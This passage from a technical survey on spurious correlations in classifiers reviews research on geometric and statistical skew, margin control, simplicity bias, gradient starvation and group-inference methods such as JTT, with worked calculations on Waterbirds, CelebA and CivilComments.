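For their main test, they trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They turned each MNIST image into 50,000 random features and added one background feature, either 100 or −100, with a magnitude about a tenth of the length of the image's feature vector. The norm of the max-margin classifier grew as they increased the number of training images to 6,400. They also varied how often the background agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100%, and completely reversed the correlation for testing. Test accuracy fell as the training correlation got stronger. Two classes from CIFAR-10 gave similar results.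 These classifiers were max-margin solutions, so stopping training too early can't explain the failure.

However, the digits are not the perfect core feature that the theory assumes. With 50,000 features and at most 6,400 images, a linear classifier could almost certainly separate even random labels, so perfect separation in training doesn't show that the features identify new digits perfectly. Part of the growth in norm may come from fitting peculiarities of individual images, which would make the explanation closer to memorization than it first appears.

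Nagarajan and colleagues used an obesity dataset with only 20 features per person, including height, weight and habits. On the original data, a max-margin classifier had perfect test accuracy and gave almost no weight to whether the person used public transport. They then selected a training set in which public transport use matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. After training on this set, the feature's share of the weight vector's length rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Test accuracy was 99.5% for people who fitted the correlation and 57.2% for those who didn't. Neither a noisy core feature nor overparameterization explains the drop, because the other features had been enough to classify everyone and there were far more people than features.

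### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, a classifier can keep weight on the background because training stops after a finite time. In the four-point example, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect a *statistical skew*.

Suppose the background agrees with the label in a share *p* of examples. At the start of training, all examples have the same loss, so each contributes equally to the weight updates. In units of one example's contribution, the average update is 1 for the core weight (the weight on the bird) and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for the background weight. With a 95% correlation, as in Waterbirds, the background weight starts growing 90% as fast as the core weight. Later training could correct this, but by then the losses are small, so the gradients are too.

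For the exponential loss $e^{-s}$, where *s* is the score on the correct side, and infinitely small training steps starting from zero, the weights at time *t* have an exact formula:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

$$w_{\text{bg}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

With *p* at 95%, this gives:

| Training time *t* | Core weight | Background weight | Ratio |
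|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 100,000,000 | 17.59 | 1.47 | 0.08 |

The background weight levels off at 1.47 and never shrinks. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing. Halving the ratio of background weight to core weight requires roughly squaring the training time.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a similar rate for any of their easy tasks in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. The ratio of the background's contribution to that of the core features falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and its upper bound is proportional to

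$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

The numerator is zero when there is no correlation and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1.

In the four-point example, this leftover weight causes no mistakes because the core weight is always larger. It matters only if a new image has a bird that is harder to recognize, or a stronger background signal, than the training images. Statistical skew therefore makes a classifier more vulnerable to mistakes but does not necessarily cause them.

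To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated training images. A duplicate adds no new constraint to the max-margin problem, so it can't create a geometric skew, but it does change the average loss that gradient descent minimizes. They made two versions of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with a background that matched the label and one with a background that didn't. These 60,000 images were the balanced control set. For the skewed set, they added copies of the matching images until there were ten for every non-matching one, which brought the total to 330,000.

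The CIFAR-10 experiment used 5,000 photographs and ten patterns of coloured lines, one for each class. Drawing every pattern on every photograph gave a control set of 50,000 images. Adding copies of the images whose pattern matched their class produced a skewed set of 455,000, with about nine matching images for every non-matching one.

In both tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on the control set and on the skewed set, then changed the strength of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label. The networks trained on the skewed sets were less robust to these changes. Since the two sets contained the same distinct images, the proportions must have caused the difference. But even the CIFAR-10 network trained on the control set was not completely robust, and they suspect that neural networks also fail for other reasons.

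The two skews need different remedies. Showing minority images more often removes the statistical skew but leaves the geometric one, because repeated images don't make a group harder to separate. Subsampling reduces both because it shrinks the majority groups. This agrees with the earlier finding that reweighting, unlike subsampling, loses its effect in large models trained for a long time.

### A perfect feature that the classifier still neglects

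Giving the background some weight doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier that gave the spurious feature positive weight and still classified every test example correctly. They therefore asked when the spurious feature outweighs the core feature, which would make accuracy on new minority examples worse than chance.

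Their artificial task also has a perfect core feature. Each input contains the label *y* itself, a spurious attribute *z* that equals *y* in 90% of training examples, and random noise δ:

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2})$$

The experiment used 300 coordinates and 1,000 training examples, with *B* set to 10 so that the spurious feature was ten times as large as the core feature. The classifier had fewer parameters than training examples, so it wasn't overparameterized in the usual sense. In the test set, the spurious attribute agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

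After 50,000 epochs, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was around 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was below 40%. The classifier was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30% of new minority examples. It had used noise to fit the minority training examples, even though a single coordinate would have classified every example correctly.

Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. The spurious feature needs a weight of only about 1/*B*, but it misclassifies the *k* minority examples. A classifier can correct these by memorizing their noise vectors, as in the 2020 model. With *d* coordinates, nearly all of them noise, the squared norm is roughly

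$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}$$

With 100 minority examples and 3,000 noise coordinates, this is about 0.14. The classifier needs some extra weight because the memorized noise slightly changes the scores of other examples, but the total stays well below 1.

They prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature when minority examples make up less than a tenth of the data, *d* is at least a constant times $k \log(3n)$, and *B* is larger than a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. This can happen even with fewer coordinates than training examples, if minority examples are rare enough.

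The experiment doesn't fit this explanation as well as Puli and colleagues suggest. With 100 minority examples and 298 noise coordinates, the rough estimate of the squared norm is 1.35, which is more than the core feature alone requires. Because $k \log(3n)$ is about 800, the theorem would cover the experiment only if its unspecified constant were below about 0.37. Slow convergence may be a better explanation. At the start of training, the gradient for the spurious weight is eight times the gradient for the core weight, because the spurious feature is ten times as large and has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label. The max-margin preference and the statistical skew both favour the spurious feature here, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

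A penalty on large weights didn't solve the problem. In a version with 800 coordinates, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties gave lower accuracy than no penalty. This is probably because the spurious feature needs only a tenth of the weight to achieve the same score, so a penalty on weight favors it.

### Uniform margins

An example's margin is its score, counted as positive when it points to the correct label. The ordinary loss keeps falling as margins grow and doesn't penalize unequal margins. A classifier that uses the background has unequal margins, because the background adds to the margin in the majority groups and subtracts from it in the minority groups. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin.

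Puli and colleagues proved that in their task, when there are fewer coordinates than training examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the core feature, because the noise has too few coordinates to cancel the difference between the groups. The proof doesn't cover overparameterized models, such as a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. These have enough coordinates, so equal margins don't guarantee that they ignore the background.

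They call their remedy *margin control*. It changes the loss so that it rises again once a margin becomes too large. The simplest of their four versions adds a penalty on the squared score *f*(*x*):

$$\ell = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\big) + \lambda f(x)^2$$

With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so training pulls every example towards that value. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed this penalty earlier, for different reasons, under the name *spectral decoupling*. The *marg-log* version uses a penalty that grows more slowly. *σ-damp* shrinks large scores before computing the loss, and *σ-stitch* treats any score above a threshold as if it were the same distance below the threshold.

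On the artificial task, the margin-control losses raised test accuracy to 100% or nearly 100%. They did the same for a small neural network with 200 hidden units, whose test accuracy had stayed below 40% with the ordinary loss even though its training loss was under 10⁻¹⁰.

### Results on Waterbirds and other data

Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. They also fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments and the spurious feature is the mention of particular demographic groups. Because the classes are unequal in size, they gave each class its own target margin or scale. They compared margin control with *Just Train Twice* and with Correct-n-Contrast, which uses one network to infer the groups and then trains a second to represent images of the same class similarly across those groups.

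The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two training runs. The first figure in each cell comes from settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the second from settings chosen by class-balanced accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 71.7 / 71.7 | 75.2 / 53.3 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
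| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 / 60.0 | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| Marg-log | 78.2 / 77.9 | 82.8 / 74.2 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 / 74.8 | 79.4 / 70.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 / 74.5 | 81.1 / 76.7 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four versions did better than ERM on every dataset, by 5 to 10 points on Waterbirds. Each was run only twice, so the ranking among the four is uncertain, and ERM's result on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The advantage is clearest when models are selected without group labels, where margin control also beat both two-stage methods on every dataset. On Waterbirds, though, selecting models this way still benefits from a validation set with balanced backgrounds.

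The comparison with the two-stage methods is less convincing on Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* scores more than 14 points lower in this comparison than in its own paper, so its result depends heavily on the settings tried. Puli and colleagues say that the published results for Correct-n-Contrast relied on an unusually strong weight decay, which their search didn't include. Margin control also falls well short of the roughly 90% that group DRO and last-layer retraining reach with group labels. If unequal margins were the main reason for the failure, one might expect margin control to bring a larger improvement.

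Ordinary training (ERM) can sometimes have a similar effect. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and only two combinations exceeded 60%. With margin control, all eight exceeded 70%. Puli and colleagues think that a large learning rate and large weight decay together make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing. In their best ERM run, the chosen network had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and minority groups, so it was far from a perfect fit. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also connects large learning rates with robustness, using an idealized network with separate parts for core and spurious features.

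In CelebA, the core feature, hair colour, doesn't predict the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues examined the mistakes of a network trained on equal groups and found many blond people labelled as not blond. Margin control still helped, so its benefit doesn't depend on the assumption that motivated it, that the core feature is perfect.

### From linear models to fine-tuned networks

*Position* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Lyu and Li that extends the preference for large margins from linear models to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed margins growing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after the networks had fitted the data. But a fine-tuned ResNet-50 starts from pretrained weights, changes its features during training and stops after a limited number of epochs, so a result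 about the limit of infinite training may be a poor guide to the network that researchers test.

The linear results apply most directly when the features are fixed and only a final linear layer is trained. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that, in this case, a max-margin classifier favours directions in which the features vary most, because a feature with a large spread needs only a small weight. The factor *B* in Puli and colleagues' task is a simple example of this effect. The paper proposes whitening the features before fitting the classifier, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening would help with the background only if the background varies more than the bird in the network's features, which the paper describes as likely because spurious features tend to be simple.

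The evidence for geometric skew in full networks is mostly by analogy. A network has no single weight vector whose norm can be compared, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far its parameters moved from their starting values. This distance generally grew with the amount of training data, but it levelled off for a ResNet trained with a decaying learning rate. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line that matched the class half the time, and accuracy fell by at least 10% when the correlation changed. Either geometric or statistical skew would produce such a drop.

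In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a spurious feature can cause a classifier to fail even when it is uncorrelated with the label. They tinted about 20 of 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20% when every test image was greenish. They explain this through the difference between the two colour channels, which contains a copy of the animal in bluish images and a negative of it in greenish ones. A classifier can therefore learn to recognize animals from that difference and fail when its sign changes. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

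The evidence for statistical skew in networks is stronger than the evidence for geometric skew, because the experiments with duplicated images changed only the proportions. Margin control improved results on Waterbirds, but limiting the scores also changes how long difficult images influence training and how closely the network fits them, so the improvement doesn't identify the cause. Theory for networks that learn their own features is still limited to small cases. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a spurious feature can suppress the core feature in a two-layer network, but the core feature in its setup is harder to learn than the spurious one. None of these studies measured the norms behind geometric skew on Waterbirds, which would require features that describe the bird without its background.

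## Simple features and the order in which they are learned, 2020 to 2025

In the easy tasks that Nagarajan and colleagues designed, the bird is as simple as the background. In photographs, the background is probably easier to learn, because forest and open water have a typical colour and texture across most of the image, while telling a gull from a crow requires details of bill, wing and outline. Several papers since 2020 argue that networks rely on the background because it is easier to learn. This tendency to rely on an easy feature rather than an equally predictive harder one is called *simplicity bias*.

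### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on data where they knew exactly which feature was simpler. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. For example, colour is a simple feature for telling white swans from bears, because a single threshold works for all of them except polar bears. Shape needs a more complicated boundary but also works for polar bears.

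The artificial inputs had 50 coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every example. In the first coordinate, one class had positive values and the other negative values. In each of the others, the two classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates a trained network used by shuffling some of them among the test examples, which removed their connection to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded coordinates changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. This was still true with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones, so the bands weren't too hard to learn.

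In a version with images, each input had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, classified these images perfectly using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. A network trained on the photographs alone had an accuracy of 95.4%, so the digit was in practice slightly more predictive as well as simpler. This difference can't fully explain why the networks used only the digit, because networks also used only the simple feature in another artificial dataset where it was less predictive. The simple coordinate in that dataset allowed only 95% accuracy, while each banded coordinate allowed 100%, and the networks' test accuracy was about 95%.

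The networks learned a boundary much closer to the training examples than one that used all the coordinates would have been. This seems to conflict with the theory that training favours large margins, but Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient Starvation* that the theory concerns margins in a network's internal features, which can be large while the margin in the input is small.

Every digit in the digit experiment matched its photograph, whereas Waterbirds has 240 exceptions. Nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to separate forests from lakes, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute the use of such partly artificial datasets to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They supply a rigorous one, but only for networks with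 one hidden layer. The shuffling test shows only what a network's answers depend on. The network may still represent the complex feature, since later researchers could decode it from networks of this kind.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on groups that are more complex for them to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

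### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the preference for easy features to a shrinking gradient. Once a network classifies most examples correctly using an easy feature, the loss on those examples and its gradient are small, so little gradient is left to drive the learning of a harder feature. They call this *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it was the more frequent features that hindered the learning of others.

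A short calculation shows the size of the effect. The logistic loss of an example with score *s* on the correct side is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, and the example contributes to the gradient in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}$$

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Before training, this is 0.5 for every example. Suppose the network then learns the background, which agrees with the label in 95% of images, and has not yet learned anything about the bird. The loss is lowest when the background contributes a score of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. The majority examples now contribute 0.05 each and the minority examples 0.95. The average gradient for learning the bird is

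$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

This is 19% of the initial 0.5, so the network learns the bird about five times more slowly than it would if the background were uninformative. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor, $4p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label:

| Agreement *p* | Gradient left for the core feature |
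|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |

When the easy feature has no exceptions, as in the digit experiment, its score can keep growing. At a score of 5, the remaining gradient is already 75 times smaller than at the start, which may be why the networks in that experiment ignored the photographs completely. In Waterbirds, the exceptions preserve some of the gradient, so the theory predicts that a network will still learn the bird, but slowly.

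Half of the 0.095 comes from the 5% of examples that break the correlation. A network can reduce the loss on these examples by learning to recognize birds, but a large network can also memorize them. Starvation could therefore leave a few images supplying much of the gradient, and memorizing those images could then remove it.

The calculation assumes that the network learns the background first, but in the four-point example above, the weight on the bird grew slightly faster. If the background signal were three times as strong as the bird signal, its contribution to the score would initially grow about eight times as fast. The signal's strength multiplies both the gradient and the score, which gives a factor of nine, and the 95% agreement reduces this to 8.1.

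Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of the effect for networks so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their parameters. For two features with overlapping effects on the training examples, let $s_1$ be the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training with weight decay. Then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so making the strong feature stronger reduces the final response to the weak one. The proof requires the overlap between the features to be small.

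They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The network normally learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the clouds slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer didn't restore the curved boundary.

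If starvation is the problem, keeping the scores small with spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared scores described above, should leave enough gradient to learn the harder feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, where the colour usually matched the label in training but only 10% of the time in testing. A quarter of the labels were wrong, which limited accuracy to 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ERM and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits.

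The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour. On blank coloured images, both networks were right only 9.4% of the time, as expected if they classified by colour. But the penalized network was less confident about colour and had also learned the digits' shapes, which outweighed the colour when both were present. This fits the starvation account well, although the researchers chose the settings using the test environment.

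On CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, averaged over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version used a separate penalty strength and target score for each hair colour, so some of the improvement may come from compensating for the rarity of blond hair. The result also doesn't distinguish starvation from unequal margins, because limiting the scores counteracts both.

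### Complexity and correlation strength

Qiu and colleagues varied the difficulty of the two features separately. Their inputs were strings of 1s and −1s. The core feature was the product of *c* of these numbers and always equalled the label. The spurious feature was the product of *s* other numbers and equalled the label in a share *p* of examples. Products of more numbers are much harder for a network to learn, so raising *c* or *s* made the corresponding feature harder.

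For an input of length *n*, the initial gradient for the spurious feature exceeds that for the core feature by a factor of roughly

$$(2p-1)\, n^{(c-s)/2}$$

leaving out constants. The first term is the same one that set the background's early growth in the statistical skew calculation. The second can be far larger. With *s* = 4 and *c* = 10, as in one of the experiments, it is $n^3$. A moderate difference in complexity can therefore matter much more for which feature comes first than the exact strength of the correlation.

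The researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on fresh examples at every step, so it could not memorize them. The network learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning. Strengthening the correlation had little effect up to a threshold, after which training time rose sharply. The factor $4p(1-p)$ would produce a similar curve, since it implies a slowdown of only 1.3-fold at 75% agreement but 25-fold at 99%.

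Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, so a delay is harmless with unlimited fresh data and time. In further experiments with limited data, slower learning of the core feature was associated with lower accuracy. Waterbirds is a small fixed dataset, so a network may fit all 4,795 images before it has learned much about birds.

The network also kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. Its hidden units separated into two groups, one for each feature, and the units for the spurious feature mostly did not change. When *p* was around 60%, the spurious feature faded later in training, but when the correlation was strong, it persisted even with regularization.

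Qiu and colleagues explain this using the average loss. If the core feature contributes a score of $\gamma_c$ to every example, and the spurious feature adds $\gamma_s$ in the majority groups and subtracts it in the minority groups, the loss is

$$p \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\big) + (1-p)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\big)$$

Minimizing this over $\gamma_s$ with *p* at 95% gives the following values. The last column compares the gradient for the core feature with what it would be without the correlation.

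| Score from the core feature | Best score from the spurious feature | Core gradient left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 43% |
| No limit | 1.47 | 44% |

Starvation eases as the network learns the core feature, but the spurious score never falls below half its starting value. This lower limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.47, which is also where the background weight levelled off in the four-point example. Qiu and colleagues write that the spurious score goes to zero as the core score grows without limit, but their formula doesn't support this. Such a network will call a new waterbird on land a landbird if the bird is hard to recognize and its core score is below 1.47.

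### Easy features in linear regression

The number of straight pieces and the number of multiplied bits are hard to apply to a photograph of a forest. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, define an easy feature by the covariance of the data, which researchers can calculate for any set of images. They split each input into a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water around it. The spurious part is easy if its covariance matrix has a large top eigenvalue, which means it varies strongly along one direction. Open water has such a direction because many of its pixels change together from image to image.

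To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and keep the water. The measure, *C*, is the covariance between the model's output on this image and the original image's label. It is zero if the model doesn't use the background.

They studied linear regression with squared loss and a *ridge penalty*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Without a penalty, and with more examples than input coordinates, *C* is zero on average, because the examples are enough to determine that the label depends only on the core part. With a very large penalty, *C* also goes to zero, because all the outputs shrink. Between these extremes, the model relies on the background.

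Their formula is easy to evaluate when each part is a single number. Let the core number have variance 1 and the background number variance $B^2$, with a correlation of ρ between them. Then

$$C = \frac{\tau \rho^2 B^2}{(1+\tau)(B^2+\tau) - \rho^2 B^2}$$

where τ is an effective penalty that grows with the ridge penalty. For ρ = 0.9, which corresponds to 95% agreement between two balanced features with values 1 and −1, the formula gives:

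| Effective penalty τ | Reliance *C*, *B* = 1 | Reliance *C*, *B* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

As in Puli and colleagues' task, the penalty favours a background with a larger spread. Bombari and Mondelli tested the effect of spread using 10,000 small photographs of boats and trucks. When they partly whitened the backgrounds, reliance on them fell.

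They also proved a trade-off between reliance on the background and ordinary test loss, the loss on new images with the same correlation as the training set. As the penalty rises from zero, test loss first falls and then rises. If the core part varies equally in all directions and there are enough examples for the number of coordinates, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where *C* is positive and still rising. Someone who tunes the penalty for ordinary accuracy will therefore choose a model that relies on the background. The background helps on these test images because most boats in them are on blue water.

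Bombari and Mondelli proved that a random-features model trained without a penalty, but with many more features than training examples, makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a positive ridge penalty. Such models can therefore rely on the background even without explicit regularization. A two-layer neural network trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks also did this.

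The theory may help explain why a strong penalty hurt ERM so much on Waterbirds in 2019, although it doesn't cover networks that learn their own features. It also describes only the final model, not the order of learning. The two are still related, because stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty. Gradient descent first fits the directions with the largest variance, which are also the directions that need the least weight.

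### Inferring groups from early mistakes

If a network learns the background before the bird, the training images it misclassifies early on should be those where the bird and background don't match. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) relies on this idea when it trains a second network on data that repeats the images the first network got wrong. Waterbirds has group labels, which made it possible to check which groups those images came from.

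They report that the selection contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of it. Together with the figures they give for the other groups, this implies roughly the following counts:

| Group | Training images | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% |

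A network that classified by background alone would misclassify all 240 exceptions and nothing else. This network misclassified only about half of them, and more than half of the images it misclassified showed waterbirds on water. Background clearly mattered, since waterbirds were almost seven times as likely to be misclassified on land as on water. But it can't explain the mistakes on waterbirds on water, and the paper suggests that the network favoured "landbird" because landbirds are the larger class.

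Removing the waterbirds on water from JTT's selection lowered the final worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Replacing every selected image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images. JTT therefore works partly by correcting the class imbalance, as well as the correlation with the background.

JTT worked best on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs. A network that trains for too long learns to classify the exceptions correctly, so they drop out of the selection. One variant kept updating the selection using the second network's mistakes. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when it updated every 10 epochs and 88.6% when it updated every 50, which suggests that later mistakes were a poorer guide to the groups.

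*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the spurious feature takes longer to learn. The study, known as SpuCo, trained over 5,000 models using ERM and eight other methods. One of its datasets, SpuCoSun, reverses the roles in Waterbirds. The network must classify the scene, and the spurious feature is an object added by an image generator, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes. The object matches the scene in 98.5% of training images.

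In the fast version of the dataset, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the other kinds of object vary in the same way. Otherwise the images are identical. Networks learn the more varied objects later, but still before they learn the scenes. The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs. Spare and EIIL also infer groups from an ERM network, while group balancing and group DRO use the true group labels.

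| Method | Fast spurious feature | Slow spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Spare | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The ERM results agree with simplicity bias, since the object that was easier to learn did more harm. JTT shows the opposite pattern, trailing group balancing by only 0.9 points when the network learned the object quickly but by 14.1 points when it learned the object slowly. Joshi and colleagues found that in the slow case the inference methods assigned more minority images to the majority groups, because the network already relied partly on the scene early in training. This made inference less reliable, but JTT still improved on ERM by 26.5 points. EIIL did about equally well on both versions, though it also fell behind group balancing on the slow one.

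Qiu and colleagues found a more complete failure. JTT and Spare identified the minority examples when the features were products of bits and the network learned the spurious feature well before the core one. With functions that a network learns in stages, however, the network picked up parts of both features at the same time. The overlap between the inferred and true minority groups, measured as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either, then stayed below 0.5, and training on the inferred groups didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

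On Waterbirds, Spare reached 91.6% in the SpuCo study, compared with 88.1% for group balancing with the true labels. This is expected if networks learn the backgrounds in Waterbirds early. Qiu and colleagues argue that in all the usual benchmarks the spurious features are much simpler than the core features, which makes these inference methods look more reliable than they would be on other data.

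## Why waterbirds on land do worse than landbirds on water, 2021 to 2025

The classifier in the worked example above gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong, but only 21% of landbirds on water. A preference for easy features should harm both groups about equally, because the background suggests the wrong label in both. Each group also makes up 5% of its class, so the correlation between background and label is equally strong for both. But only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. As a result, landbirds account for 14.8% of the training images with a water background, while waterbirds account for only 1.6% of those with a land background.

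### How much each background should count

The group counts determine how strongly a classifier should weigh the background if it aims to be right as often as possible. The calculation below is arithmetic on the training counts, not a measurement of any network. Let *b* be what the classifier can tell about the bird and *a* the background. If the two are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a waterbird:

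$$\ln\frac{P(\text{waterbird} \mid b, a)}{P(\text{landbird} \mid b, a)} = \ln\frac{P(b \mid \text{waterbird})}{P(b \mid \text{landbird})} + \ln\frac{n_{\text{waterbird},\,a}}{n_{\text{landbird},\,a}}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the bird, and the second depends only on the counts. Independence is a reasonable assumption for Waterbirds because, within a class, the background doesn't depend on the particular bird.

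On land, the second term is ln(56/3,498), or −4.13, so the classifier should answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance is at least 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. On water, the term is ln(1,057/184), or 1.75, so the classifier should answer "landbird" if the appearance is only 5.7 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird.

Both numbers combine two effects. The background adds 2.94 in favour of the class it usually accompanies, which is the same ln(0.95/0.05) as in the gradient starvation calculation. The class sizes add ln(3,682/1,113), or 1.20, in favour of "landbird" on either background. The class sizes therefore work against waterbirds on land and help landbirds on water. Balancing the training data changes the evidence needed from the bird as follows:

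| Training data | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 4.13 | 1.75 |
| Classes balanced | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Groups balanced | 0 | 0 |

### The effect on ambiguous birds

These thresholds matter only if some birds are hard to recognize. Suppose the classifier summarizes each bird in a single number that is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the class averages are Δ standard deviations apart. The evidence from the bird then has a standard deviation of Δ and an average of Δ²/2 in favour of the correct class. The error rates of the two minority groups are

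$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4.13 - \Delta^2/2}{\Delta}\right) \text{ for waterbirds on land,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.75 - \Delta^2/2}{\Delta}\right) \text{ for landbirds on water}$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Setting Δ to 3.14 reproduces the observed 40% error on waterbirds on land, and the other error rates follow from it:

| Group | Observed error | Calculated, original proportions | Calculated, classes balanced | Calculated, groups balanced |
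|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 21% | 16% | 26% | 5.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 40% | 40% (fitted) | 26% | 5.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 5.8% |

With one fitted number, the calculation puts all four groups in the right order but underestimates the other three error rates. It also produces a large difference between the minority groups without assuming that waterbirds are harder to recognize than landbirds.

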